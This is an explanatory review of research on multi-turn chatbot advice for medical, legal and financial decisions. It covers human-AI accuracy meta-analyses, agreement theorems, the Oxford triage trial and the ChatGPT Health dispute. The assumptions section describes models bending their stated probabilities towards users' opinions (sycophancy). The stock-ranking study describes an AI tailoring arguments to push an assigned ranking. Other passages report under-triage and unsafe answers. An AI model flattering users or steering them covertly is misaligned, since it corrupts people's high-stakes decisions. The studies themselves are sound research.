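# Multi-turn AI advice in high-stakes decisions and its effect on human judgement

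## Multi-turn AI advice and how decision quality is measured

Multi-turn AI advice is advice that a person gets from an AI system over several messages instead of in one answer. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT this way for medical, legal, financial and personal decisions, and researchers have begun to test whether doing so improves those decisions.

A turn is one message from the person together with the AI's reply (some papers call it a "round"). For example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has a sudden, severe headache, and it asks whether her neck is stiff. She says it is a little stiff and that she has slept badly, and the chatbot lists migraine, tension and bleeding around the brain as possible causes. She asks whether she can wait until morning, and it answers. This consultation has three turns. If she comes back next week with a question about blood pressure tablets, that is repeated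 use, which means several separate conversations with the same AI over time.

A high-stakes decision is one where an error can seriously damage health, liberty, money or safety and is hard to undo. Her choice between an ambulance and bed is one, and accepting a plea bargain or moving a pension can be too. A leaflet or a symptom checker's one-line verdict would have given her static advice, which is a fixed recommendation shown once, with no chance to reply. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) point out in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that most research on AI-assisted decisions has looked at something close to static advice. The AI gives a prediction, sometimes with an explanation, and the person accepts or overrides it.

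### How many people ask

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the figure at one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or a little over 200 million. The company counts everything from reading a lab result to building a healthier routine, so high-stakes decisions make up an unknown part of the total.

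Surveys of users show the same growth. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Rahman and colleagues cite a figure of more than 200 million people a month asking generative AI for financial advice. They add that a fifth of the Americans who had followed such advice did so at once, without asking the AI anything further, so a good deal of AI advice is still single-turn in practice.

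It is less clear how often people act on what they read. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of those 63 had followed the advice and 19% had cross-checked it. Both shares were lower than for search engines or health websites. The sample is small, though, and chatbot use has grown a lot since the survey.

### What to compare with what

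Decision quality here means how good a person's final choice is by a standard the researchers set beforehand. Researchers often use a vignette, a written case in place of a real patient, and ask a panel of doctors for the right answer. In other studies, they judge the choice by a later outcome. Most studies score each choice as right or wrong, which is convenient but treats a needless trip to the emergency department and a missed brain haemorrhage as equal errors.

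With a standard in hand, they can measure four things:

- how often people are right alone;
- how often the AI is right alone, usually after a researcher has pasted the complete case into it;
- how often people are right with the AI;
- how often people are right with their ordinary resources, such as a web search.

Comparing AI advice with the resources people ordinarily use is closest to real life, since few people with a frightening symptom consult nothing. AI advice may improve on unaided judgement but not on a search engine. A University of Oxford trial with members of the public compared AI advice with ordinary resources.

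"Better than the person alone" and "better than the AI alone" are different claims, and a study can support one while refuting the other. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. The same researchers ran a bird-identification task with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In that task, people with the AI scored 90%, better than both people alone (81%) and the AI alone (73%).

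Which claim matters depends on the decision being made. A hospital choosing between software that sorts incoming cases by itself and software that advises a nurse who sorts them needs the comparison with the AI alone. That comparison is partly artificial for the woman at home, because nobody gives the AI a complete case on her behalf. She has to decide which symptoms to mention and whether to go.

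### The 2024 meta-analysis and its update

Both examples come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known attempt to combine this research. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that other researchers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, so that results from tasks with different scales could be compared.

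Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). They call doing better than the person alone "augmentation" and doing better than both "synergy"; other papers call the latter "complementarity". Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46), but where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). On tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most of the decisions of interest here, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27).

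These results describe earlier systems more than current chatbots, because the AI in those experiments was mostly not generative. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the same literature and found that the typical study was a single session with about 30 cases, after which participants were not told the right answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which showed no clear effect in either direction.

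*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis from the team behind the 2024 paper, pools 1,955 results. It estimates that people working with AI outperform people alone by g = 0.53, but do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by g = 0.35. That loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the change could be due to chance. Stronger models would also increase the loss, because the AI alone would beat the person in more studies, and combinations did badly in those studies.

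Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show at most that AI helps people. The results also vary so widely between studies that neither average is a good guide to a particular setting.

Some recent work finds that people working with an AI can outperform the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. People working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than both people alone and GPT-4o alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from the same year, also raised people's scores. The large gap between the two models was much smaller when people worked with them.

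### Gains, losses and where a person starts

An average improvement can conceal people whom the conversation made worse. Some simple bookkeeping brings them into view.

Let *a* be initial accuracy, the share of judgements that are right before the conversation. The gain rate is the share of initially wrong judgements that are right afterwards. The loss rate is the share of initially right judgements that are wrong afterwards. After the conversation, the right judgements are those that started right and survived, plus those that started wrong and got corrected:

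accuracy afterwards = *a* × (1 − loss rate) + (1 − *a*) × gain rate

Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves

**change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × gain rate − *a* × loss rate**

This is an identity, so it holds for any group whose judgements researchers scored as right or wrong both before and after the advice. It does not explain the group's behaviour.

Suppose a conversation has a gain rate of 0.30 and a loss rate of 0.10, so that it corrects three in ten wrong judgements and spoils one in ten right ones. That sounds like a good trade. Whether it is depends on *a*:

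| Accuracy before | Gained | Lost | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 × 0.30 = 12 points | 0.60 × 0.10 = 6 points | 66% |
| 75% | 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points | 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5 points | 75% |
| 90% | 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 points | 0.90 × 0.10 = 9 points | 84% |

The same conversation therefore helps a novice but harms an expert, who has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. The break-even initial accuracy is the gain rate divided by the sum of the gain and loss rates, here 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

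Both rates vary from person to person. A specialist may resist a bad suggestion that a layperson would accept, which lowers her loss rate. Her remaining mistakes are probably on hard cases, where the AI is also more likely to be wrong, and that lowers her gain rate. If she starts at 90% accuracy and has a gain rate of 0.30, the identity implies that the conversation improves her accuracy only if she loses fewer than about one in thirty of her right answers.

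In the middle row, accuracy stays at 75% even though 15 judgements in every 100 switched between right and wrong, half of them for the worse. Researchers who give one group the AI and another group nothing can compare only the averages, so they would report no effect. To measure the gain and loss rates, they have to record each person's judgement before the conversation starts, and many do not.

At least when stakes are high, there is reason to consider losses separately from gains, because the people who lose a right answer are not the people who gain one. A patient whom a chatbot talked out of going to hospital does not benefit when it corrects another patient's mistake. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term counterfactual harm for cases where the AI undermines a correct judgement that the person was already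 able to make. Its algorithm caps this harm separately from the AI's failures to help.

### Following the AI when it is right

Keeping the gain rate high and the loss rate low depends mostly on when people follow the AI. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. Calibrated reliance means following it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

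A person with no such calibration can't beat both herself and the AI merely by choosing between their answers. Suppose she adopts the AI's answer in some fraction *f* of cases, without regard to whether it is right. Her accuracy is then

*f* × (AI's accuracy) + (1 − *f*) × (her own accuracy)

which always lies between the two. In the hotel-review task, a person who took the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases would reach 69%, the figure that people with the AI in fact achieved. They may have been more discerning than that, but the result doesn't require it. No value of *f* produces the 90% in the bird task. If those participants were choosing between their own answer and the AI's, they must have followed it more when it was right.

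Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it, which fits the split in their data. If this is correct, it is a problem for the public use of chatbots, because the people with the most to gain from advice would be the least able to tell good advice from bad.

Conversation complicates the measurement of decision quality because a person who can ask questions and object may arrive at an answer that neither they nor the AI had at the start. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* provides some evidence of this. People improved on their own baseline even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which simple copying would not produce.

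### Outcomes that are not decision quality

Many studies of AI advice measure something other than whether the decision was good, such as satisfaction, usually because it is easier to collect. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a random half of certain doctors' patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot to consult before their appointments. Patients with access received fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests, and reported lower satisfaction with their visits. The chatbot would count as a failure if judged by satisfaction alone, but its effect on patients' health is unclear. Fewer prescriptions might mean less overtreatment, or that some patients went without drugs they needed, and Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall.

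Confidence is not a reliable measure of decision quality either. In the KFF poll, 69% of adults who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false information in its answers, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Regular users may have become better at this with practice, but it is just as possible that confident people use chatbots more. The poll did not test whether anyone's confidence was justified.

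An AI can also become more persuasive without a detectable change in how much people trust it. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, and rankings moved towards the AI's. Participants' ratings of its correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness showed no detectable change, so measuring trust alone would have missed the influence. The study could not measure whether the influence improved decisions, because Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose stocks with no correct order, and gain and loss rates require a right answer.

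## Why more exchange should help in theory

Mathematical results give good reason to expect people to decide better after a longer conversation. Some concern one person who receives more information before choosing, and others concern two parties who know different things and take turns stating their opinions. All depend on conditions that a person talking to a chatbot may not meet.

### The value of free information

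Suppose someone can choose now, or first learn the answer to a question at no cost and then choose. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that learning the answer first cannot lower her expected payoff, provided she updates her beliefs correctly. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

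The proof is short. Without the answer, she picks the option with the highest expected payoff. With the answer, she can still pick that option whatever the answer turns out to be, so she can do at least as well as before. She switches only when the answer makes another option look better, and if she has updated correctly, the other option is better on average in those cases. Writing U(*a*) for the payoff from option *a*, *e* for the answer and E for an expected value,

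average over *e* of [max over *a* of E(U(*a*) given *e*)] ≥ max over *a* of E(U(*a*))

The two sides are equal when no possible answer would change her choice.

Suppose 1,000 people are in the same position as the woman with the sudden headache and, to use invented numbers, 40 of them have bleeding around the brain. Of those 40, 30 have a stiff neck, as do 240 of the other 960. Staying at home with a bleed is 20 times as bad as a trip to hospital. If nobody checks their neck, it is better for everyone to stay at home than for everyone to go, because staying does as much harm as 40 × 20 = 800 trips, and going means 1,000 trips. If a chatbot prompts them all to check, the 270 with stiff necks should go and the other 730 should stay, including 10 who have a bleed. The total harm then falls to the equivalent of 270 + 10 × 20 = 470 trips.

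Their accuracy also falls. Staying at home was the right choice for 960 of the 1,000 people, or 96%. After the question, only 750 choose correctly, because 240 go to hospital unnecessarily. Good's result concerns the payoff the person cares about, so a study that counts every error equally could classify a worthwhile conversation as harmful.

Philosophers still argue about the theorem's limits. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, gives the usual answer to apparent exceptions, which is that learning has some hidden downside in those cases. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, who probably include most patients. Such a person might put the chance of a bleed between 1% and 10% and be unable to narrow it further. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that the correct advice is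 to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

### Agreement between people who start from the same beliefs

In a conversation, each side may know something the other doesn't. The standard model has two Bayesians, people who assign a probability to every possible state of the world and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. These probabilities are called priors before the evidence and posteriors after it.

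Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's posterior, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end. But they need not have seen the same evidence, or know what the other saw.

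Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities, with each revising theirs in light of what the other has just announced. If each can distinguish only finitely many situations, they arrive at the same number after finitely many steps. The paper includes examples in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers for arbitrarily many steps and then suddenly agree.

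An example from the essay *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* shows how this reasoning differs from haggling. A coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, with equal probability. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one flip, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both put the chance of a heads-biased coin at 90%. When the first person announces 90%, the second infers that she saw heads too, possibly on the other flip, and raises his estimate to about 94%, even though the two already agreed.

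*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite list of alternating opinions could have come from two perfect Bayesians. The probabilities stated in a chat log are therefore not enough to prove that either side reasoned badly.

The theorem would have little practical interest if the conversation had to last for years. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), began by suspecting that it might, and proved the opposite. For two people with a common prior who take turns to announce their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1,

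**number of messages needed ≤ 1 / (δε²)**

Here ε is how close their estimates must come, and δ is the acceptable chance that they still differ by more than ε. The ceiling is 64 messages, or 32 turns, if both are 0.25, and 1,000 messages if both are 0.1. Surprisingly, it does not depend on how much either person knows.

The bound follows from tracking the average square of their estimates. Each message raises this average by more than δε² as long as the two estimates are more than ε apart with probability at least δ. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and this level of disagreement can last for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

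Aaronson acknowledges that the theory bears little resemblance to real argument. Under the theory, if Bob puts the chance of an event at 5% and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Nobody can hold a probability for every state of the world, and a person and a language model have no particular reason to share a prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires neither a complete set of probabilities nor a shared prior. In its setting, a doctor and a model see different things about the same patients. The doctor might notice how a patient reacts to touch, while the model draws on a far larger set of past cases. For each patient, they exchange predictions until they are within ε of each other, then learn the outcome and go on to the next.

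A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases she puts at 70%, the event happens in about 70%. Collina and colleagues require a stronger condition called conversation calibration. Each side must also be calibrated within each group of cases that the other side has just given the same probability. So among the patients whom the doctor has just put at 30% and the model now puts at 60%, about 60% must have the disease. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies this automatically. Simpler forecasters can satisfy it too, since the condition involves only the last two predictions, not the whole conversation.

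Under conversation calibration, disagreement leads to more accurate predictions. In that group of patients, moving from 30% to 60% lowers the average squared error by (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09, because 60% is the true rate. At each step, either most pairs of predictions agree or the predictions improve noticeably. Squared error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements must eventually run out. Over a long enough series of cases, the two sides' predictions come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 2/(δε²) messages, which is twice Aaronson's bound. The final predictions also have a lower average squared error than either side's first ones.

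In another version, each side names only the action it favours, such as ordering a scan, so the doctor need not give numbers. They stop when each side estimates that the other's choice is within ε of the best available, which takes about 1/(δε) messages.

Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, so a developer could build the model's half, but the doctor's half remains an assumption. The algorithm also needs many cases, with ground-truth feedback after each one. The number of cases sufficient for the guarantee grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is about 260,000 when both tolerances are 0.25 and a billion when both are 0.1, before any constant factor. A hospital network might reach the smaller number. For a single conversation, such as one patient asking about one headache, the guarantee holds only if both sides are perfect Bayesians with a shared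 prior.

### Agreement without accuracy

Aaronson's bound concerns how soon two people agree with each other, and he explicitly does not address whether they agree with reality. An example adapted from *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between agreement and accuracy can be as wide as possible.

A doctor and an AI each see one yes/no fact about a patient. Each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and neither gives any information about the other. The patient has the disease exactly when the two facts differ.

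| Doctor's fact | AI's fact | Disease | Each side's estimate | Estimate from both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 50% | 0% |
| yes | no | yes | 50% | 100% |
| no | yes | yes | 50% | 100% |
| no | no | no | 50% | 0% |

Whatever the doctor's fact is, the AI's is equally likely to match it or not, so she puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI's estimate is 50% for the same reason. They agree from the start, but neither learns anything from the other's estimate, because it would have been 50% whatever the other's fact was. Repeating their estimates for a hundred turns wouldn't change this. If the doctor mentions her fact instead, the AI can work out at once whether the patient has the disease.

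Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that agreement could fall short in this way, but proved that such cases are rare. A slight imbalance would remove the problem in this example. If the AI's fact is yes 51% of the time, the doctor's estimate is 49% when her own fact is yes and 51% when it is no, so the AI can infer her fact from her estimate. This is less reassuring in practice, because it relies on her reporting to the nearest percentage point and on the AI knowing exactly what a two-point difference means, whereas a real doctor would say "about fifty-fifty" in both cases.

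Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) later proved, in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, that agreement does bring accuracy when information has diminishing returns, so that each extra piece adds less than the one before. The two facts have increasing returns, because the first is worthless alone and adding the second gives the full answer.

*Collaborative Prediction* relaxes that condition. For a family of prediction rules that use both sides' facts, it requires that whenever one of them beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one side's facts also beats that guess, if only slightly. Given this and a stricter form of conversation calibration, the final predictions are on average about as accurate as the best rule in the family. Linear rules, which give each fact a weight and add up the results, meet the condition. But matching the best linear rule may be a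 weak guarantee. In the two-facts case, that rule is to answer 50% every time, and the doctor and the AI already match it before they start talking.

The same paper contains the most direct argument for conversation over static advice. In some problems, no way of combining the two sides' first predictions does as well as pooling their facts, even though all the best rules are linear. Exchanging further predictions can do better there because each one reveals a little more about the facts behind it.

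How much an exchange reveals depends on what the two sides share. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem with three hidden facts divided between two perfect reasoners. If they exchange exact probabilities, they learn everything useful within three messages. If they exchange only the action each prefers, both repeat the first speaker's choice forever, and a quarter of the time they would have chosen differently with all three facts. Two sides can agree on an action quickly because a recommendation alone carries so little information.

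Agreeing early can also greatly reduce the payoff. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, construct problems that an ideal exchange of *b* yes/no signals would solve, but in which the two sides immediately agree on an action with a payoff of at most 2^(−*b*/2), where the highest possible payoff is 1. When *b* = 10, the payoff is at most about 0.03.

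### What the results assume

The case for longer conversations rests on five assumptions, though no single theorem needs all of them:

- Both sides report what they believe. A patient who plays down her drinking breaks the link between her opinion and the evidence behind it.
- Both sides update correctly on what they hear.
- The AI's answers do not bend towards the listener's opinion.
- The facts that matter reach the other side, either directly or through opinions precise enough to reveal them.
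- Attention costs nothing.

It is hard for people to update correctly on someone else's stated probability. In the coin example, the listener had to work out what the speaker had seen to say 90%. The essay's author doubts that people can do this reliably and concludes that they should share their observations and analysis. A patient who is told "70%" by a chatbot has a harder task than most listeners, because she has little idea what led it to that number.

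Language models do often bend towards their users, and Shi and colleagues have a simple model of what this does to a conversation. If the AI's honest probability is *p* and the other side has just said *q*, the AI reports

½ + *c*(*p* − ½) + λ(*q* − ½)

A value of *c* above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ means sycophancy. With both set to 1, an AI whose honest estimate is 80% reports 60% to someone who has just said 30%. A listener who knew *c* and λ could recover the 80%. Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from past cases can do the same. They also tested the correction on pairs of language models solving mazes, with each model seeing a different view. It consistently improved the models' decisions, whereas their uncorrected probabilities were often no more useful than recommendations alone. No people took part in the test, and a person in a single conversation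 has no past cases from which to learn λ.

The attention a conversation takes matters even in the headache example. Asking about stiff necks saved the equivalent of 330 trips across 1,000 people, or a third of a trip each. If the time, worry or delayed treatment involved in reaching that question is worse for the woman than a third of a trip, she would have been better off without the conversation.

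### Unequal partners

Noorani and colleagues object that the agreement theorems treat the two sides as interchangeable, when a person and an AI are not. The person is accountable for the decision and its consequences. She also chooses whether to consult the AI, how far to trust it and when to stop.

A user's power to end the conversation matters because agreement may not last. Bedaywi and colleagues show that two sides can agree on an action and then change their minds if they keep talking, and that in some problems reaching a lasting agreement takes longer than telling each other everything they know. A user who closes the chat as soon as the AI endorses her plan may be stopping at an agreement that one more question would have undone.

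The objection is to the choice of goal, not the mathematics. A theorem about average error allows counterfactual harm to some people as long as others gain more. Noorani and colleagues limit that harm instead of aiming for agreement, and they assume nothing about how the person reasons.

Such a limit can also block useful questions. In the headache example, the question about stiff necks caught 30 bleeds but turned 240 right choices into wrong ones, so a strict cap on reversals would have ruled it out. Noorani and colleagues' framework lets users avoid this by defining harm so that needless trips don't count, but they would have to decide beforehand which errors they will accept.

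## What people tell a chatbot and what they take from it

The agreement theorems assume that the AI receives the relevant facts and that the person makes good use of its answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford trial that compared AI advice with people's ordinary resources, tested how well members of the public supply those facts and use the answers. When given the whole case, the models nearly always identified a relevant condition. Yet the people who consulted them chose what to do no better than people who mostly used a search engine, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

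### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a patient at home deciding whether and how to seek care. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario mixed the symptoms with details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions worth considering in each case.

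Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults took part online and completed up to two scenarios each. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. People with a model could send it as many messages as they liked. Everyone then chose an action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

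Bean and colleagues also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for mentions of any condition on the doctors' list.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole case | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action, given the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
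| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When given the whole case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the models named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies a rate of at most 48%. The control group was also more likely to name one of the conditions that the doctors had marked as dangerous.

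The AI users and the control group showed no detectable difference in how often they chose the right action. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and both groups tended to under-triage, or judge a case less urgent than it was. The models could help less with this choice because, even when given the whole case, they were right only 56.3% of the time on average. Llama 3 did better than its own users, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

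The trial collected only final answers, so nobody can calculate gain and loss rates from it.

### Facts that did not reach the model

The models mentioned a relevant condition 18 to 32 percentage points less often in conversation than when they had the whole case. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms in later messages, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did.

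One participant, for example, asked Command R+ about the gallstones scenario without saying where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which would have pointed towards gallstones.

Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first left this out, though it was in the scenario. Bean and colleagues present the two cases as an example of how inconsistently models respond to similar messages, but part of the difference probably came from what the participants wrote. Lying down was still bad advice, since the three symptoms both people reported can also mean meningitis.

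A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to raise anything else. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

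Outside a trial, people may supply even less. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024. A typical question was "How do I get rid of my headache?" Depending on the chatbot, doctors rated 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers as problematic and 5% to 13% as unsafe. One fault they looked for was failing to ask about something critical, such as whether a woman with bleeding had been through the menopause. However, the questions came from common search-engine queries, and people may write more to a chatbot than they type into a search box. Each chatbot also had only one turn, so it could not use the answer to any question it asked.

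One remedy is for the AI to lead the questioning. Laypeople in Google's *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) valued this even when it delayed the AI's answer by several turns.

### Suggestions that people did not use

More information was lost between the model's replies and participants' final answers. When a model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants included one in their final answer at most about half the time.

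On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants named 1.33. The doctors' list included 34.0% of the models' suggestions and 38.7% of the conditions participants named. If participants had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been right, so their own judgement added very little and their reliance on the models was barely calibrated.

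The scoring exaggerates the loss. Bean and colleagues asked for all relevant conditions, counted an answer as correct if it contained one match, and took nothing off for wrong guesses. A participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored as well as the conversation, around 66% to 73%. Some of the fall to below 34.5% is due to participants listing only a few conditions. Real patients also need to know what to do more than they need a list of conditions, and the AI users did as well as everyone else at choosing what to do.

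Some of the models' answers made the choice harder. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model first gave a correct answer, then added incorrect ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another reply recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants appear to have judged the advice by its manner, and one said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

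People could sometimes correct the model. In the kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

Participants' opinions of chatbots were a poor guide to how much the chatbots had helped. Those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend AI models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they were no better at choosing the right action and worse at identifying medical conditions.

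### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers usually test a model's medical ability with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, with scores above 60%. But a model's score on a condition barely predicted how well people using that model would handle it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

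An exam question gives the relevant facts in a sensible order and lists possible answers, including the right one. In a real consultation, someone first has to find and organise those facts by taking the patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap, because tests start from cases that someone has already organised. Exam questions also leave out the person receiving the advice, who has to choose among the suggestions and act on one.

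Testing with simulated patients makes the model hold a conversation, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did much better than real participants, both at choosing the right action and at naming a relevant condition. They gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge who uses everyday language and keeps messages short. GPT-4o then consulted each of the three models, in 300 conversations altogether. It chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

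Simulated patients' results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people chose the right action only two to three points more often. How well simulated patients named conditions was unrelated to how well real people did. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios for each model, but the finding that the simulation overestimated people's performance overall does not depend on them.

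One likely reason is that the simulated patients were too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people reading the same scenario mention different things and believe different replies. Another is that telling a model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. GPT-4o could name a relevant condition in nearly 95% of these cases by itself, so when it plays the patient it is probably better than a layperson at choosing which symptoms to report and which suggestion to accept.

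### Role-played illness and older models

None of the participants was ill, so they had no pain or fear to keep them asking questions, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Real patients can also check for symptoms that the scenario doesn't mention, such as a stiff neck. But the participants had their symptoms written out in clear English and didn't have to think through a severe headache, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. This problem affects the comparison with the control group less, because the control group was role-playing too. A later hospital experiment in China avoided it by offering a chatbot to real patients.

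The scenarios also covered common conditions, whose symptoms many people already know. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for rarer conditions, where a search engine may be less helpful.

A more serious problem is that all three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether real users would benefit. More medical knowledge could do little to help models name conditions, since the old ones already did so in 95% of cases when given all the facts. Here, newer models would have to improve mainly by asking better questions and making their best suggestion easier to recognise. They have more room to improve at choosing the right action, which the old models often got wrong even with all the facts.

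A much larger trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people. It compares laypeople who use a DeepSeek model with laypeople who use a search engine. Participants first guess without help, according to the summary on Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, so the design could separate gains from losses, which the Oxford trial could not do. But the trial finished in July 2025, so it can't show how people do with current models either.

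### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Researchers have tested more recent models in studies without human participants. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own institution, describes a test of ChatGPT Health. The team wrote 60 cases, and three doctors decided how urgent each was. The team then ran each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 exchanges, varying the patient's race and gender, barriers such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but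 still advised waiting.

OpenAI objected that people do not use the product this way. A spokesperson quoted by Advisory Board (2026), a US healthcare research firm, said it is designed for follow-up questions that add context, not for a single response to a scenario. The test did rule out follow-up questions. Under its instructions, the model had to pick one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

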